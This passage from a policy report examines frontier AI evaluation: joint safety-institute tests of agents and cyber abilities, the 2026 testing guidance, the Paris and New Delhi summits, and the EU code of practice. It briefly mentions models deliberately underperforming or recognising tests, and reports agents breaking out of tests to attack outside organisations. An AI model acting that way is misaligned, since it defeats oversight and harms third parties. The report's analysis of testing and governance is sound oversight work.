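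The larger, closed model passed between 33 and 57 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and about 46 per cent on average. The smaller, open model passed between 14 and 35 per cent, and about 23 per cent on average. Those rates are well below the results from the second exercise, in which the models only answered questions. Seah and colleagues treat this as a sign that agents are harder to make safe, but the two exercises also used different models and topics.

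The agent passed 23 per cent of tasks, but the 77 per cent it failed included harmless failures as well as harmful ones. An agent also failed a harmless request if it refused outright, and it failed a task in the third group if it could not work the tools. Agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks in English.

Incompetence can also make an agent look safer. The Canadian institute found that the open model did 8 points better on data leaks in Farsi than in English. Its researchers suspected that the model was worse at following the hidden Farsi instructions, not more careful, since it also failed to operate many of the translated tools. They expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable. If they are right, the pass rate would falsely reassure a government that relied on it, because the next model may be better at following Farsi instructions.

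Translating the tools caused further errors. If a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the tool's code, the agent searched for someone who did not exist. The institutes discussed such cases and reviewed the code by hand, but they could not test every translated function.

The French institute concluded that an overall pass rate is extremely difficult to interpret when the tasks are so different, and preferred to report each group separately. It also wrote new questions for the automated judge, including whether the tools had failed. The answer can help an evaluator distinguish an agent that would not do harm from one that tried to but could not.

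### How far to trust an automated grader

Two language models graded the agents, and people annotated the same transcripts. One model's grades differed from the human verdict in 15 to 36 per cent of cases, depending on the language, and the other's in 23 to 41 per cent. The overall pass rates in English and Hindi were only 3 points apart, and grading errors this frequent could easily hide a gap of that size or produce a false one.

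The graders were usually too lenient. In one task, an agent was asked to move money out of stolen accounts, and the graders classified the request as harmless. In another task, a grader recognised that the agent had started the harmful task but still recorded an "outright refusal". But in Mandarin both graders were stricter than the people, so an evaluator could not correct for leniency by subtracting a fixed amount.

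Human annotators also disagreed with each other. One might accept an agent sending a patient's data to a doctor without anonymising it, while another would call that a leak. The Network checks its graders against human judgement, so annotators need written rules for borderline cases before their judgements can be a good standard. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) met the same difficulty in a follow-up test of data leakage, which used 12 tasks that were more realistic, such as helping a new employee settle in.

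### What the cybersecurity tests showed about set-up

The British institute led the other half of the exercise, which focused on what raises or lowers a score. Two open models, called E and F, attempted hacking puzzles that require finding a hidden string of text. Forty puzzles came from Cybench, a professional-level set, and 79 from an easier set called InterCode. The institutes gave each model ten attempts per task and then changed one setting at a time.

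The choice of puzzles mattered most. In one comparison, model E succeeded in about 67 per cent of attempts on InterCode and 10 per cent on Cybench. A developer could truthfully report either number as its model's performance on "a recognised cybersecurity test".

Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. When the institutes raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, model E tried far more distinct actions, but its average InterCode score fell by about 39 per cent. Model F barely changed, possibly because its other settings already limited the randomness. In the fraud and data-leak tests, the South Korean institute had tried eleven temperatures on a different model and found no significant effect on safety. Evaluators therefore cannot use one test to decide which settings are safe to ignore in another.

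Several other changes had less effect than the institutes expected:

- New instructions that told the agents to reason step by step did not help. Model E's InterCode score fell from 67.5 to about 62 per cent, although the fuller statistical analysis found no significant effect.
- When the institutes removed one of the agents' programming tools, the agents usually found a way to do the same work with another.
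- Doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, produced almost no extra successes.

Token limits can still matter. Model E reached its limit in about 81 per cent of its failed attempts on Cybench, mostly by repeating itself. But Seah and colleagues warn that a stronger model might use extra tokens well, in which case a low limit would understate its ability.

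The same attempts can produce different scores depending on how they are counted. On 45 of the 79 InterCode tasks, Model F succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. An agent that succeeds at a task one time in five has an average score of 20 per cent, but if the attempts are independent, it has an 89 per cent chance of at least one success in ten tries. The average is the better guide for a customer who needs reliable work. The chance of at least one success is more relevant to the risk from an attacker who can keep trying without being caught, because the attacker may need to succeed only once.

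Faults in the test setup caused some of the failures. In one task the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and four out of ten attempts failed because of this mistake. In another, the agents could not download a file that the institutes' staff could open in an ordinary browser. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40 per cent of model F's failed InterCode attempts and 13 per cent of model E's. A better agent might have worked around many of these faults, but the scores probably understate what the two models could do.

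### The guidance of 2026

The Network published its first guidance on best practice in July 2026, when members met in Seoul again. Many of its recommendations address problems that the exercises had exposed. For example, it advises testers to run small trials before a full test, have people check automated graders and search the transcripts for technical faults.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also says that evaluators should always score answers in the same way, but may adapt the prompts if they want to know what each model can do, since a prompt that suits one model can make another perform worse. They should record every prompt change they try, the model's version, the company that hosts it and whether its safeguards were on. The host matters because some providers run a compressed version of a model, which may be less capable.

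The guidance makes progress on one of the eight specification questions, the choice of method. If two institutes followed it, a reader could find out why their scores differed. The guidance does not settle which tests to run, how much elicitation is enough or what should happen after a bad score. It also leaves out agents, uplift studies and tests of safeguards, although the ministers had promised in 2024 to work on "safety testing guidelines". The Network intends to give agents particular attention next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

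The guidance is mainly for third-party evaluators who work for businesses and governments. Developers do not have to follow it, and no government promised in Seoul to require it.

### Access before release

Neither Seoul text gives a government institute the right to examine a model. Unless national law grants that right, an institute that wants to test an unreleased model has to ask the developer, who decides when to share it and which version to share.

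*First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) reported that the American and British institutes had tested an Anthropic model together. Hersey also saw signs that the United Kingdom was moving away from requiring developers to submit models for testing. In spring 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public before sharing it with the British institute.

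The joint exercises largely avoided the problem because all but one of the models the institutes tested had open weights, which anyone could download and run without the developer's help. Such models suit research on methods, but once an open model can be downloaded, it is too late to advise its developer against releasing it.

The terms of an institute's access also affect what it may publish. The Seoul texts set no minimum for publication, and an institute that relies on a company's consent has a reason to accept the company's conditions, as METR did when it let OpenAI review its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Some secrecy would be sensible even without this pressure. For example, the Canadian institute would withhold dangerous test questions partly because publishing them could let future models train on the answers.

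The British-led cybersecurity report shows how much a state-led evaluation can disclose. It states which puzzles the agents attempted, how often, with which tools, at what temperature and within what budget, and it describes the faulty files. These details let readers catch mistakes, including one in the report itself. The detailed results show that model E was sensitive to temperature, but the list of key findings attributes this to model F.

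However, the two models are unnamed, so an outsider can assess the method but cannot repeat the test on the same models or use the scores to decide whether either one is dangerous. In the second exercise, the institutes named both models but did not reveal which results belonged to which. Anonymity is reasonable in research on methods and may make developers more willing to cooperate, but a government that wanted to inform the public about a risky model would have to name it.

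### Money, goodwill and models that notice tests

One objection to state-led testing is that the institutes lack the resources to do it well, particularly when frontier developers release new models every few months. The third joint exercise had 70 named contributors, yet its fraud and data-leak results come from a single run for each model and language, and the cybersecurity team had time to try only two alternative prompts.

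The French institute responds by setting priorities. It advises evaluators to decide first who will use a result and what finding would change that person's decision, then to start with light tests and run more thorough ones only if these show something. That is a sensible way to spend a small budget, but a light test with little elicitation could miss an ability, and the institute might then stop testing because it found nothing.

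The second problem is that developers can refuse access, and money would not solve it. The institutes' published replies mostly concern the quality of evidence. In them, the institutes ask evaluators to explain their methods and limitations, so a report on a model that an institute saw late, or only in its public version, should disclose this. Disclosing these limits protects readers from false confidence, but it does not give the institute access to the model.

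Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The Network responds by making tests more realistic and reporting any signs of recognition, but it concedes that a model may recognise a test without showing it.

### The example developer and its government

The ministers encouraged organisations that develop AI to seek to assess, prevent and mitigate its adverse impacts, and they reaffirmed developers' particular responsibility for safety. But they specified no test, so the example developer could claim that its single automated run was an assessment. The developer's home government, if it signed the statement, has recognised a role in promoting external evaluations, and could act on this by asking the developer to let the national institute test the model before release. If the developer refused, the evaluation would not take place, but nobody would have broken a commitment.

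The institute could still test the model as an ordinary customer the day after release, but it would see only the public version, with its refusals and filters, and the public would already have access.

The Network's guidance would at least let the institute ask better questions about the company's test, such as how many times the company ran each question, whether a person checked the automated scores, and which settings it tried and discarded. The company ran its test once, on one afternoon, so it could well have missed something the model does two times in ten. If it had found a high score, it would have had no government threshold to compare it with. The ministers agreed that meaningful help with a biological weapon is a severe risk, but they did not agree on how much help counts as meaningful.

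## The Paris summit of 2025 and the New Delhi summit of 2026

In Seoul, ministers had aimed to produce proposals on thresholds for severe risk before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and companies had promised to publish their safety frameworks by then. The statement governments signed in Paris contains no thresholds. A year later, in New Delhi, governments endorsed a declaration that does not mention evaluation. Companies there promised to evaluate their models, but mainly for how well they work in different languages and cultures.

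### The Paris statement of February 2025

The text is the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which the Council of the European Union circulated to delegations three days before the summit opened. It is separate from the Paris text of November 2026. Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) lists the summit's five themes as public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance.

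The signatories want AI to be safe, secure and trustworthy. They praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety, and they note the voluntary commitments made there. They promise to keep addressing one risk, the one AI poses to the integrity of information. They set no test or deadline for frontier models and do not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A government would find it hard to breach any of this, since noting a commitment only acknowledges that someone else made it.

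About 60 countries and organisations, including China, signed the statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined. A British government spokesperson said that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. A stronger clause on testing might have answered the British objection, but it would probably have made the American government more wary of where such texts might lead.

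### The New Delhi declaration

India hosted the next summit in February 2026. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 88 countries and international organisations had adopted the declaration when it came out late on 21 February. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a later total of 91. The United States and the United Kingdom endorsed it, as did China, Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine.

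The Embassy of India, Belgrade's copy of the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) does not contain the words "evaluation", "testing", "safety" or "risk". In the section closest to the subject, "Secure and Trusted AI", governments recognise the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". They also recognise the development of the Trusted AI Commons, a platform for "technical resources, tools, benchmarks and best practices" that anyone can adapt. This is the declaration's only reference to benchmarks. Governments could find useful tests on the platform, but the declaration does not call for them to run any or to ask developers to do so.

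The word "appropriate" appears twice, once about open-source applications and once in "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". Neither use concerns evaluation, so the four readings of "appropriate evaluation" from Bletchley do not apply. None of the eight specification questions has an answer here.

The declaration uses "voluntary" ten times and promises to respect national sovereignty, which probably helps to explain the number of endorsements. At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, rejected centralised oversight of AI, and nothing in the text contradicts him. Britain's endorsement is more difficult to reconcile with its position in Paris, because the governments in New Delhi said only that a deeper understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important", which barely addresses the harder questions about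 national security.

The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a revised draft, dated 10 February, in which the security section already had its final wording, so the weak language was not a last-minute concession.

### The companies' two commitments

On 19 February, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, a separate text for companies that is also voluntary. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), a consultancy's account of the summit, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket among the signatories. ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026), a news agency report, gives the fullest account of the terms.

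The first commitment is to publish statistics on how people use AI, anonymised, aggregated across many users and sorted into categories. A company might report, for example, the share of its users' conversations in Kenya that concern programming and how that share has changed in a year. The statistics are meant to help governments make policy on jobs, skills and education. Companies have until the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, to publish the figures themselves or contribute them to an international project.

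This is a duty to disclose by a deadline, which most of the earlier texts lack, but it has little to do with dangerous capabilities. Usage data describe what people did with a model after release, so they cannot inform the decision to release it. Aggregation also hides rare events. If ten users out of 100 million had sought help with a weapon, a table of economic uses would not show them.

The second commitment does concern evaluation. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026) gives its title as "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations". According to ThePrint, companies will test multilingual abilities in a "subset" of languages and cultures, and each can choose its tools, benchmarks and AI systems. They will also work with local partners to develop and apply tests for underrepresented languages.

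The companies therefore choose the models, the languages and the method. They set no date for the tests, no passing score and no consequence for a bad result. The reported terms do not require companies to publish scores, although The Asia Group expects them to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima reporting framework. Still, the companies themselves made the promise, and a signatory that tested its models only in English would clearly break it.

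### A test that a model passes in English and fails in Hindi

A multilingual evaluation measures how well a model performs the same task in different languages. A contextual evaluation also checks whether the task resembles what people in a particular place need. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) uses health advice to explain the difference. Tuberculosis is common in India and much rarer in parts of the West, so a health test written in English and translated into an Indian language may leave out questions that Indian patients would ask.

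In this invented example, a clinic wants a chatbot for patients with tuberculosis. One test question asks whether a patient should stop treatment when the symptoms go away. The correct answer is no, because treatment lasts for months and the disease can return if the patient stops early. The model answers correctly in English. But because tuberculosis carries a stigma, a woman in Uttar Pradesh might not name it and instead ask in everyday Hindi whether she can stop "the tablets" now that her cough has gone. The model mistakes the tablets for ordinary cough medicine and tells her that she can stop.

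The evaluators write 100 questions in a textbook version and a version local patients would recognise. They test the model on both versions in both languages and set a pass mark of 80 correct answers.

| Version of the questions | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook wording | 92 | 84 |
| Patients' wording | 81 | 61 |

The model passes both tests in English, but in Hindi it passes the textbook test and fails the one that resembles real use. A company that had only translated its English questions would have reported 84 and concluded that the model was ready. The English score for patients' wording shows that indirect questions are harder in English too. Without it, the evaluators might have blamed the whole drop from 92 to 61 on Hindi.

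With 100 questions, the margin of error on the lowest score is about ten points either way, so that failure is unlikely to be due to bad luck. The scores of 81 and 84 are too close to the pass mark for the evaluators to be confident that the model would pass again.

Good tests of this kind are scarce. Bhatia and colleagues cite a Microsoft Research survey that found some languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. Many multilingual tests are also not designed for a particular use, such as health care. One better example is Samiksha, a set of tests that Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project developed with Indian community health workers, who could explain which terms people use and how long they want answers to be.

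### How this differs from testing for dangerous capabilities

A high score is desirable in the tuberculosis test, where the developer responds to a low one by improving the model, but it is a warning in a test of help with biological weapons. The methods therefore differ. Evaluators of a health chatbot should use the version and settings that patients will get, because they want to know how it performs in ordinary use, whereas evaluators of dangerous capabilities use elicitation to find the most a model can do.

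Language also matters less in evaluations of dangerous capabilities. If a model answers virology questions better in English than in Hindi, an attacker can ask in English and translate the answers if necessary. An evaluator measuring a model's maximum ability would normally test it in its strongest language, so repeating the test in twenty more languages may add little.

Safeguard tests involve both subjects, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Telugu. An attacker needs only one language in which the refusal fails. The government testing institutes had already seen this weakness in their second joint exercise.

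It is unclear whether the New Delhi commitment covers such tests. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), another consultancy's analysis, interprets it as extending safety testing to multilingual capabilities. ThePrint, however, reports that the companies' stated aims are better performance and "high-quality experiences for users across the globe". Those terms allow safeguard tests but do not require them.

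### Evidence of follow-up

The usage statistics are not due until the Geneva summit, so no company can have missed that deadline yet. The evaluation commitment has no deadline, so slow progress is hard to distinguish from a breach.

Anthropic already had some related work under way. The Asia Group lists its locally relevant evaluations with Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI among the announcements made around the summit, and according to The Decoder, the company was also improving its models in ten Indian languages. Both projects were public by the time of the summit or shortly before it, so neither is evidence that the pledge changed what the company does.

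Commercial interest may encourage testing in some languages more than the pledge does. India has 100 million weekly ChatGPT users and is the second-largest market for both ChatGPT and Claude, so OpenAI and Anthropic have good reason to test their models in Hindi regardless of the pledge. They have much less reason to test in languages with few paying users. The freedom to choose a "subset" therefore matters most for speakers of those languages, whom the commitment is supposed to help.

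Two months after the summit, Bhatia and colleagues worried that the commitments could become a "mere box-checking exercise". They asked for evaluators independent of the companies, regular publication of detailed results, and reports back to the communities that help with the tests. These requests cover much of what the companies left unspecified.

### Did the summits drop safety or widen evaluation?

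Judging by their official texts, there is a strong case that the summits dropped the safety agenda. Singh's *For People, Planet, and Progress* traces the change from Bletchley's focus on existential risks to New Delhi's focus on "diffusion, adoption, and development outcomes". Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that the official outcome omitted these risks. Some policymakers told her that the summit felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting, and that the shift from governance to commerce had begun in Paris.

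Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, was more positive. In Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026), he called the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and urged governments to make them binding. But he mostly approved of there being any commitments at all.

Bhatia and colleagues make a better case for the substance, calling the promise of multilingual evaluation a "massive step forward" because existing tests do not capture the languages and circumstances in which most people use AI. This is a fair criticism of the earlier texts. The Bletchley signatories wanted "appropriate evaluation metrics", and a metric that works only in English is not appropriate for someone who asks for medical advice in Hindi. Wrong advice of that kind is also more common than an AI-assisted biological attack, though far less catastrophic.

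Both judgements are right, since they concern different kinds of test, and the two kinds can be done together. A company that has paid Telugu speakers to write questions about health could also pay them to write dangerous requests, and check whether the model refuses. One sentence in the companies' text would have covered this. The endorsing governments could also have repeated what they had already accepted at Bletchley or Seoul. Neither happened, which supports Brakel's complaint, though the earlier promises still stand. All seven global companies named as signatories in New Delhi had also signed the Seoul commitments.

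### The example developer in Paris and New Delhi

Neither governmental text would prevent the example developer from running its single weapons test the day before release, or from running no test at all, even if its country signed both.

If the company signed the New Delhi commitments, it would have new obligations to publish usage statistics by the Geneva summit, test a model in several languages, and work with a local partner on at least some underrepresented ones. To save money, it could probably meet the reported testing terms by choosing an older model, paying a university to write fifty questions each in Swahili and Nepali, running them after its new model was on sale, and keeping the scores private.

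The company could then truthfully announce that its models had undergone "multilingual and contextual evaluation in partnership with the Global South". That sounds more thorough than its earlier claim of appropriate evaluation, but no one would learn from it whether the new model can help a novice make a biological weapon, or whether it refuses to do so in Swahili.

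## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

In July 2025, between the Paris and New Delhi summits, the European Commission published a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models and sets the most detailed written minimum for testing them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the "clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects developers to test their models. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that offer their models in Europe are bound by the law behind it, the EU's AI Act, whether or not they sign.

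### Article 55 and the value of a signature

Article 55 of the Act covers providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's closest equivalent to frontier models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, providers must evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and must conduct and document adversarial testing (red-teaming). activeMind.legal's *Article 55* also lists duties to assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level and to report without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Article 55 does not name particular tests, set a minimum testing period or mention outside evaluators, and the code supplies those details.

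According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the code can show that they comply with the AI Act by adhering to the code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than proving compliance another way. The Commission also promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the code. Samwald and colleagues, who chaired the drafting, state in the safety chapter that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so a company could in principle follow the code and still break the law. UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*, a law firm's guide, therefore overstates the benefit when it describes it as a presumption of compliance.

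### Which models and which dangers

The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can change this threshold as technology develops, under the provisions reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*.

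A numerical threshold leaves less room for argument than the Seoul definition, which let OpenAI say that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because the company had better models. The code does allow for such cases by letting a company treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an older reference model if the new one scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, creates no foreseeable new kind of danger and has no known difference that would materially raise the risk. The company is then exempt from several duties, including external evaluation, but it has to run the benchmarks and justify the comparison to the AI Office.

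The reference model must normally have gone through the code's full risk assessment. The concession's weak point is that a model on sale before July 2025 can qualify without one, as long as the company knows enough about the model and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

Every signatory has to assess four dangers:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
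- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- harmful manipulation, for example of large populations through personalised deception

A signatory must also look for other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, and run open-ended tests that might reveal something unexpected. For each of the four listed dangers, it must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. Anthropic, for example, signed the code, so it must give the AI Office a measurable tier for cyberattacks, although none of the thresholds in its public policy specifically covered them.

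### When the tests take place

During development, the company runs light, often automated tests at trigger points it chooses, such as a certain amount of training computation. It then completes a full assessment before putting the model on the market. Its safety framework must be final at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, so the company cannot write the rules after seeing which ones the model would break at launch.

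The code sets no minimum gap between the end of testing and the release, but it describes at least 20 business days of testing as appropriate for most risks and methods. Those days cover designing or adapting the test, fixing faults, running the test and analysing the results. A company that first advertises for 20 business days to find an outside evaluator would therefore have to start about eight weeks before release.

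After release, the company must update its assessment if something undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, such as a serious incident or a new tool that makes the model more capable. It must also send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

### How good the tests have to be

Samwald and colleagues require an evaluation to be accurate in its own setting, with, for example, enough questions and no test answers in the training data. Its results must also be a reasonable guide to what the model does outside the test, and other researchers must be able to reproduce them.

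Elicitation must be at least state of the art. Testers must minimise the risk of missing an ability, whether because they prompted the model badly or because the model deliberately underperformed. They must also match the skill of the attackers relevant to the danger they are studying. If the concern is a criminal group that could retrain a model to remove its refusals, only typing questions into the public version is not enough. Elicitation must also match expected use, so a model that customers will connect to a web browser must be tested with one.

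The company has to give evaluation teams enough computing power, staff and engineering support to find software faults or refusals that lower the scores. Team members might qualify by having a doctorate, having designed a widely used test or having worked in a relevant field for three years, though these are only indications. Access can include, "as appropriate", a model's internal calculations, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards, but the code does not explain which risks make which level of access appropriate.

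### Outside evaluators

Independent external evaluators must also test the model unless it qualifies as similarly safe or safer. A company may proceed without them if it starts looking early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still fails to appoint anyone qualified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

An evaluator counts as independent if it does not depend on the company financially or otherwise and is free to reach its own conclusions. Most private evaluators will want to be paid, and the definition does not specify how large a fee creates dependence.

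For monitoring after release, a signatory must also give an "adequate number" of outside evaluators free access to the most capable public version of its model and to a version with the fewest safeguards. The signatory may not retaliate against evaluators for publishing their findings, provided they follow rules on matters such as user data, and normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. OpenAI's right to block some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol would be hard to reconcile with that rule, but the rule covers only monitoring after release. For earlier tests, the code respects existing confidentiality agreements.

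### The decision and the report

A signatory may proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation. A score slightly below a tier may therefore not be good enough. If the risks are unacceptable, the company must add safeguards, reassess the model and, as necessary, withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Seoul signatories made a similar promise, but under the code the company must defend its decision to a regulator.

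It does so in a Safety and Security Model Report, which must contain:

- the reasons why the risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would fail
- all results relevant to the risks, with the method, elicitation and scoring rule behind each
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- the access and resources that internal and external testers received
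- available reports from outside evaluators, or a justification for having none
- a general account of how the company expects to develop the model over the next six months

The scoring rule alone could change a reader's conclusion, as it did in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the code, a company could still choose the rule that gives the lowest score, but the AI Office would at least know that the company had made a choice, and could request more samples to check it.

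The company must give the AI Office the report by the day the model goes on sale, redacting only what national security law requires. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full version up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends an interim report without delay. The company does not need the Office's approval to release the model.

| Question | What the code provides | What it leaves open |
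|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Models with systemic risk, with a presumption above 10²⁵ training operations | How quickly the figure will follow better training methods |
| Who tests? | Qualified staff and, with two exceptions, independent outsiders | When a paid evaluator stops being independent |
| When? | During development, before release and afterwards | How long before release testing must end |
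| For which capabilities? | Four listed dangers, plus others the company identifies | Which further dangers count |
| By what method? | Rigorous tests with state-of-the-art elicitation | Which particular tests |
| With what access? | Up to model internals and a version with few safeguards | When that much access is "appropriate" |
| What does a result trigger? | No release while the company considers the risks unacceptable | Where the company sets its tiers |
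| Who is told? | The AI Office in full; the public through a summary "if and insofar as necessary" | How much the public learns |

### What "state of the art" means and who decides

The code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond the best practice that developers accept among themselves. In a dispute, a company therefore cannot defend a weak test by showing that all its competitors use the same one, because the code requires evaluations of at least state-of-the-art quality. The word "appropriate", which was hard to interpret in the Bletchley Declaration, will often mean the state of the art in the code too, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk.

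The state of the art, as a legal standard, changes without any amendment to the law, so a test that met it in 2025 could fall short in 2027. This suits a young science, but it leaves companies without a fixed text that sets out the current standard. Published research and the International Network's guidance would be good evidence of it, although some of the best methods may be known only inside the companies. Article 55 makes the problem worse by requiring protocols that are both "standardised" and at the state of the art, because the state of the art may advance while a standard is being agreed.

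The company initially chooses the method. It must record its key decisions and its reasons for relying on a particular practice, and show these to the AI Office on request. The Office can disagree, and it also influences how the code is interpreted through guidance, which signatories have agreed to take into account, and through a taskforce of signatories that it chairs.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) shows how open-ended terms can be made specific. The report covers the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for risk, including the duty to give those people "appropriate resources". It interprets the wording using its context, its purpose and practice in other safety-critical industries, and turns the main provision into a detailed checklist. Evaluation could use a similar checklist for outside access.

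Technical standards bodies could settle other details, since the code allows signatories to rely on international standards where these cover its provisions. If a company challenged a Commission decision, the courts would make the final ruling, as they do on what counts as "appropriate" security in data protection law. The AI Act therefore gives an outsider the authority to reject the developer's interpretation, which the Bletchley texts did not do.

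Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, doubts that this authority has much effect. She argues that companies still largely decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. The last claim is too strong for signatories, who must keep records. But those records are for the AI Office, so she proposes a public classification of such choices that would let outsiders compare companies too. Her broader criticism holds for the tiers, which each company writes for itself.

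### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. In September 2026, the Commission's list had 21 names, plus xAI, which had signed only the safety chapter. Many of the 21 are small firms, and the safety chapter concerns only the few developers of the most advanced models. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI publicly set out in July 2026 how its practices match the code.

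Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The second complaint has some basis, since Article 55 of the Act contains no rule about external evaluators, random samples or 20 business days. It is less clear whether those details exceed the Act or only explain how to comply with it, because a company that rejects them still has to show that its own tests reflect the state of the art. UGGC Avocats notes that the Commission has announced stricter controls for companies that do not sign. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories either.

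### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model, order changes and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Commission can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. But it wrote in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that "in one important way, nothing changes in August", and it prefers to begin with informal talks.

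The Commission's power to examine models is the clearest advance on the declarations, which left government institutes dependent on a developer's consent. A regulation that took effect on 10 August, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), allows the Commission to require access to model weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, at levels at least equal to those of the company's own employees. The Commission can tell the company to switch off logging that would reveal what the Commission's testers are doing. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies in at least the previous twelve months. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures before opening formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market.

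Using these powers requires people with the right expertise. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* mentions a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, whose work includes model testing.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) put the number of recipients at more than 30 in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the requests to more than 30 companies concerned copyright and summaries of training data. A separate set covered safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release.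 Each request must include a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* noted that the requests came weeks after several well-publicised security incidents at AI companies. In July, OpenAI agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's models had also attacked outside organisations during tests. In October, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, from the Swiss outlet cash.ch, named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

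Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers disputed whether the Act covers these cases. The code is clearer because it requires signatories to report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including during development. Signatories must send an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, or within two days if the breach seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.

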